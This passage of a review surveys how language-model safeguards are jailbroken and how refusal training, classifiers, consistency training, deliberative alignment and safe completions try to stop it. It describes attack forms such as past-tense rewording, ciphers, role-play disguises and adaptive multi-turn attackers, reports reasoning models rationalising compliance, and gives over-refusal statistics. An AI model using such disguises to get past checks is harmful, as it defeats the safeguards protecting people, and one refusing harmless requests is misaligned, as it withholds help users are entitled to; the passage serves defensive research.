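Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat, using personality traits and political attitudes instead of dangerous requests. For one trait, their fitted values predicted that about three sentences would be enough, close to what they observed. They also estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in its base model. They conjecture that RLHF may therefore make bad behavior rarer but easier for a prompt to single out.

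Besides a positive α, the proof requires the bad source to behave badly after every possible prompt. The bad source must also remain distinguishable from the good one by at least β per sentence on average, however long the text becomes. If β were only 0.01, the same calculation would give about 2,400 sentences, roughly the length of a short novel. The framework also assumes that every sentence has a definite score for how good or bad its behavior is.

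Even if all of this holds, the theorem proves only that a suitable prompt exists, not that bypasses must stay easy to find. The proof draws the prompt from the bad source, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge a real attacker can't access. In their experiments, they used a copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly, which a person typing into a closed chatbot doesn't have.

The guarantee also covers only the behavior of the next sentence. An enthusiastic but useless reply could count as bad behavior, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a long, correct set of instructions. It applies to a model without a safety classifier. A classifier might even recognise a prompt relatively easily if the bad source is far more likely to produce it than the good one.

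FAR.AI's cost estimates for a universal chemistry jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. The theorem may apply to the models behind both products, but it can't explain that difference, which depends on how well each developer's safeguards work.

The theory could help explain why, surprisingly, some of the models in Cisco's study were harder to jailbreak in longer conversations. Each refusal becomes part of the conversation and shifts the odds back towards the good source, so a user who works over several turns may need more text overall.

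### From small open-weight models to the strongest ones

Nearly all the evidence on internal structure comes from open-weight models, because outsiders can't inspect the internals of proprietary ones. Many of the open-weight models studied have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and several date from 2023 or 2024. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to larger models or to the leading proprietary ones.

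Model size alone doesn't seem to be the main problem. Their single direction worked in models with up to 72 billion parameters, and Herring and colleagues also found their pattern at that size. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Refusal was easier to detect from internal activity in the larger models, but at every size a classifier using all of that activity did better than the best single direction. Liu and colleagues found that the concentration of the refusal signal in Qwen models depended more on the training version than on size.

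Differences in training are therefore a bigger reason for caution. The best clue comes from gpt-oss-20b, in which no single direction controlled refusal. It is more like today's leading models than Llama 2 is, because OpenAI released it in 2025 and trained it to reason before answering. Results can also differ within one model family, as Li and Liu's retraining experiment on two Qwen models showed.

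A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before its visible answer, so the first few tokens it generates may not be the first few tokens of that answer. The extra reasoning gives it more chances to identify a harmful request, but it can also lead the model to justify answering, as happened with the o1 models. We can't tell which happens more often in current reasoning models from measurements at the first token of a small chat model's reply.

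Leading models can probably also recognise harm without refusing, because several have behaved that way. There is much less reason to expect that they depend on one direction or on 50 neurons. Public tests don't settle the question, because classifiers can hide faults in refusal training, as SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra showed. Finding out whether that training is shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense would require comparing the finished model with its base version token by token, and only the developers can do that for closed models.

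## Whether better training can fix refusals

Better training can make a model much harder to jailbreak, and some models released in 2026 improved without refusing more harmless requests. Still, no published method reliably stops attackers who keep adapting. The main remedies differ in what they train, and their developers tested them on different kinds of requests.

| Remedy | What developers train | What they tested it on |
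|---|---|---|
| Refusals for a known trick | The chatbot, on examples of that trick | Mostly the same trick with new requests |
| Rapid response | A safety classifier, on imitations of a few observed attacks | Six kinds of attack and altered versions of each |
| Consistency training | The chatbot, to treat a disguised request like the plain one | A mix of familiar and new jailbreaks |
| Deliberative alignment | A reasoning model, to apply a written policy before it answers | Known jailbreaks, and harmless requests that sound harmful |
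| Safe completions | A reasoning model, to give the most useful answer that is still safe | Safety-related requests from real ChatGPT users |

### Patching one trick at a time

A developer who learns of a new jailbreak can add examples of it to refusal training. This can work well against that jailbreak. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, learned to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense after training on a few hundred examples. But the model may learn to recognise the phrasing instead of the harm. For example, a bookshop chatbot trained to refuse requests for limericks about the murderer may still comply when asked for a sonnet.

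Retraining sometimes protects a model against new tricks too, as it did for the larger of the two models that Unit 42 retrained. But developers can't count on that, and they can't write training examples for every combination of tricks.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, accept that some jailbreaks will get through and study how quickly a developer can block them afterwards. Their best method retrains a safety classifier that reads the user's message, and leaves the chatbot unchanged. Once someone spots a successful attack, a language model writes many imitations of it, each with a different request. The classifier then trains on these imitations and ordinary messages.

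The researchers tested this with three chatbots on six kinds of attack, including ciphers, gradual requests and PAIR, and on altered versions that the classifier hadn't seen. For example, after training on one type of cipher, it was tested on Morse code. Training on a single example of each kind of attack cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the original kinds and more than 15 for the altered versions.

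After training on the observed examples alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average across both sets. Adding 1,000 imitations per attack lowered that to about 1.3%. Another method, which had a model write text-matching rules, worked well on the original attacks but lost much more of its advantage on the altered versions.

These are impressive numbers for one example per attack, but the altered versions closely resembled attacks that the classifier had trained on. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with an entirely new kind of attack. Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can detect a successful jailbreak after the answer has gone out. They acknowledge that detecting it afterward isn't good enough when a single answer could cause serious harm.

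The classifier blocked few extra harmless messages, but this result probably looks better because the researchers trained it on ordinary messages from WildChat, the same collection of ChatGPT conversations they used to measure false alarms. They had also filtered out inappropriate content, so the test contained few of the borderline questions that a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

### Training for the same answer

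Consistency training aims at the general problem that changing a request's form can change the model's decision. Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested it at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They treat sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, as the same kind of failure as a jailbreak.

Suppose a user asks whether 2 + 2 is 4 or 5, and the model correctly answers 4. Another user asks the same question but adds that they like the answer 5. The developer saves the model's answer to the plain question and trains the model to give that answer to the second question too. For each pair, training tries to minimise

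loss = −ln p(answer to the plain request | request with the added text)

If the model gives the saved answer a probability of 0.2 when it reads the added text, the loss is about 1.6. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1. The model generates the saved answers itself, so nobody has to write them. If the developer changes the policy later, new training data can follow the new policy automatically.

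The researchers also tried matching the model's internal activity instead of its words. This version minimises the average squared distance between the activity on the two requests, measured at the tokens that both requests end with:

loss = average of ‖activity with the added text − activity on the plain request‖²

For jailbreaks, the researchers disguised harmful requests from HarmBench, for instance with role-play or by hiding them in a long list of harmless requests. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. ClearHarm is a set of clearly harmful requests, to which they added jailbreaks. XSTest and WildJailbreak supplied harmless requests that look harmful.

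| Training | Jailbreaks that worked, ClearHarm | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Match the words | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Match the internal activity | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Copy refusals from an older Gemini model | 11.2% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Matching the words stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but it also raised refusals of harmless WildJailbreak requests, which resemble jailbreaks in style, from 2% to about 25%. Every disguised request in the training data was one the model should refuse, so the model may partly have learned to treat a disguise as a reason to refuse. A consistent model would still answer a harmless question in an odd format.

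Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data, as developers normally do, would fix much of this loss of helpfulness. They chose the training settings by a score that balanced safety and helpfulness, and some other settings improved safety less but also reduced helpfulness less. After training, Gemma 3 27B answered as many XSTest questions as before, while the attack success rate on ClearHarm fell from 76.4% to 11.0%.

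The last row of the table doesn't fit the theory well. Compared with training on the model's own answers, training on refusals copied from an older model gave less safety but preserved more helpfulness, so it isn't clear that using the model's own answers is what matters for jailbreaks. Most of the benefit may come from showing the model many disguised harmful requests paired with refusals. For sycophancy, the model's own answers worked better than old ones, although the old ones came from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

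The jailbreak tests included both disguises used in training and new ones, and the averages don't separate them. The sets of harmless requests were also small, with 86 from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers. When the researchers checked its judgments on difficult examples, they agreed with it 91% of the time about unsafe answers but only 79% about refusals of harmless requests.

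The objective needs only two requests with the same meaning, so a developer could also use it with past-tense questions, translations or verse. Irpan and colleagues suggest combining it with Qi and colleagues' method of teaching a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. The objective can't fix a bad answer to a plain request, because it would train the model to answer the reworded versions badly too. Someone must also decide whether a claim of permission is irrelevant before a developer can use the objective on requests that include one.

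### Reasoning over a written policy

Ordinary refusal training shows a model many examples and leaves it to infer the rules. Deliberative alignment teaches it the rules directly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
2. It gives the model the relevant part of its safety policy with each request, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the saved text.
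3. It trains the model on these examples, so that the model learns to recall the policy and reason about it without seeing it.
4. It uses reinforcement learning, with a reward model that can read the policy, to improve the reasoning further.

This could help a lot with changes of form. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help avoiding the police in a message encoded by swapping letters. The o1 model decodes the message in its reasoning, works out what the user wants, recalls the policy and refuses. Because it has already put the request into plain English, it can refuse without having seen that encoding in refusal training.

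In its report on o1, OpenAI (2024) compared the model with GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers. An automatic grader produced these results.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests handled safely | 71% | 92% |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 92% | 94% |
| Harmful requests with images handled safely | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images answered | 48% | 96% |

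On text, o1 was safer and also slightly more willing to answer harmless questions. On images, it was slightly less safe but refused far fewer harmless requests. But the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment.

Another limitation of the jailbreak tests, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment*, is that people had designed the jailbreaks against models that don't reason in this way. New jailbreaks might target the reasoning itself. There was already some sign of this in the past-tense results, where the o1 models sometimes used the historical framing to justify an answer.

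Reasoning can therefore help a model understand a disguised request, but it can also lead the model to find an excuse for answering. Later models give some reason for optimism. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, o3 resisted past-tense questions better than the Claude models did. OpenAI also reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 did better on a jailbreak test than the previous reasoning version, while the version that answers immediately did worse than its predecessor. Grading errors caused part of that drop, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A better experiment would test the same model with and without reasoning on encoded requests, past-tense questions and false excuses.

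Some unsafe behavior may also survive safety training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behavior in safety-trained models back to the base model and uses this finding to make answers safer without retraining.

### Safe answers instead of yes or no

Deliberative alignment, as OpenAI first used it, still had the model either comply or refuse. This works poorly for dual-use requests, where the same question may come from a professional or a criminal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about igniting fireworks electrically. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused a more suspicious version that asked for the same information. The wording changed the model's assessment of the user, but the answer would have been equally dangerous either way.

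Safe completions shift attention from the user's intention to the content of the answer. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without the risky details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, it then receives

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop chatbot who the murderer is. With made-up scores, four possible replies would earn these rewards:

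| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the murderer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drops a heavy hint | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Refuses without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Declines, then discusses the plot up to the last chapter | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a response that scores zero for safety scores zero overall, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but scores low, so the model does best by giving a safe answer that is also useful.

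OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity to match. The old policy required the model to refuse anything that resembled instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether an answer would make the harmful act materially easier, so the model may describe in general terms how car thieves work but may not give a usable method. It should still refuse someone who openly says they want to hurt people.

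Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, then tested both on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on openly malicious ones, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity.

Its safe answers to malicious requests also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. The scoring method makes this gain less impressive. A bare refusal gets 1 and a reply with safety information gets 2, so a model that learns to explain its refusals will almost automatically score higher.

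The human ratings are better evidence. Reviewers saw both versions' answers to 2,000 requests about illegal behavior, without knowing which version wrote which answer and without reading OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other's. They found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the other 30%, and the rest were ties.

The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On 620 requests related to biological risks, an automatic grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's, which OpenAI trained with safe completions. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the new training may account for only part of the improvement.

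Safe completions are the most promising of these remedies against false claims of permission, because the model's answer depends less on what the user claims. If the model withholds the dangerous details from everyone, an attacker gains little by lying. But a licensed fireworks technician doesn't get those details either, and a general answer is of little use to a security professional who needs working code to check a repair.

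The study's main results come from ordinary ChatGPT requests, so they don't show how well the method resists deliberate rewording. It might do fairly well, because writing a request as a poem can hide its subject more easily than the contents of a detailed answer, but the model would still have to detect what it was about to write.

### The price of refusing more

A model could stop every jailbreak by refusing everything, so a safety result means little without a test for over-refusal. XSTest has 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 similar-looking questions that a model should refuse. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a model trained to give a fixed refusal message refused 76.0% of the unsafe questions and 9.2% of the harmless ones.

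*OR-Bench* (2024) is much larger, with 80,000 harmless prompts that models might wrongly refuse, a harder set of 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts as a check. It also calls refusal "a false binary" in its conclusion, because a model can often help while leaving out the harmful part of an answer.

Both tests are becoming outdated. According to *ORFuzz* (2025), fixed tests like these often fail to provoke over-refusal in newer models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) raises the same concern about XSTest. A model with a good score may handle these well-known questions properly but still refuse other harmless ones.

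Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many people, because harmful requests are rare. As in the example of Fable 5's new classifier, if one request in 10,000 is harmful, a 1% false-alarm rate blocks about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. Blocking only one harmless request for each harmful one would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%.

Further improvements can lead the model to refuse even more harmless requests. Suppose new training raises the share of harmful requests that a model refuses from 90% to 99%, but also raises the share of harmless requests it refuses from 1% to 2%. In a million requests, 100 of them harmful, the model refuses 9 more harmful requests and about 10,000 more harmless ones, or more than 1,100 for each additional harmful one. That may be worthwhile if the harmful requests are for help with biological weapons, but hardly if they are for rude jokes.

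An XSTest score needs adjusting before it is used in this calculation, because the test's questions are unusually likely to provoke a refusal. After consistency training, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 22% of them. If one harmless request in 100 were like those on XSTest, and the model answered all the others, its overall false-alarm rate would be 0.22%. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the model would refuse about 22 harmless requests for each harmful one it received. The share of XSTest-like questions varies by product, and a coding assistant probably gets far more of them than a recipe app.

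### Results from models released in 2026

Fixed jailbreak tests also become less useful over time. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI had to remove examples from one such test because all its models, including the old GPT-4o, consistently handled them safely. A more serious problem is that real attackers keep trying after a prepared list of attacks fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that defences that pass fixed tests can fail against attackers who adapt to them.

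OpenAI used both kinds of test for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model's new robustness training uses jailbreaks written by automated attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The gain is large, but it overstates how much the newer model has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the attackers had written the prompts in its fixed tests to break earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. Those prompts are a better test of whether the training carries over to new attacks, and OpenAI reports high refusal rates on these tests.

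These tests covered the model without the safety classifiers that protect the finished product, so they are unusually good evidence about training. A refusal rate of 91.5% still lets 8.5% of tries succeed. If each try independently had that chance, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, although the real figure would probably be lower because requests differ in difficulty.

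OpenAI also ran automated attackers that read the model's replies and changed their approach over several turns. The model passed only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers differed considerably from the ones used in training. But Mowshowitz notes in his review, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, that Astra's worst-case results were still far from 100%. He concludes that a determined person will jailbreak the model, though outside monitoring may still catch them.

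OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come from refusing more requests of every kind. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from accounts it considers high-risk. This avoids imposing the same limits on everyone, but honest users with flagged accounts will get less help.

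Anthropic's reports show that the tradeoff hasn't disappeared. When Anthropic tested hacking requests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 gave safe replies to most harmful requests in single-message tests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. These tests covered a wider range of subjects, most of which are probably easier to judge than computer security.

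Anthropic still relies on strict classifiers for its strongest models. In September, the company said that Claude Fable 5.1's classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but would still block some harmless work because the new model was better at hacking.
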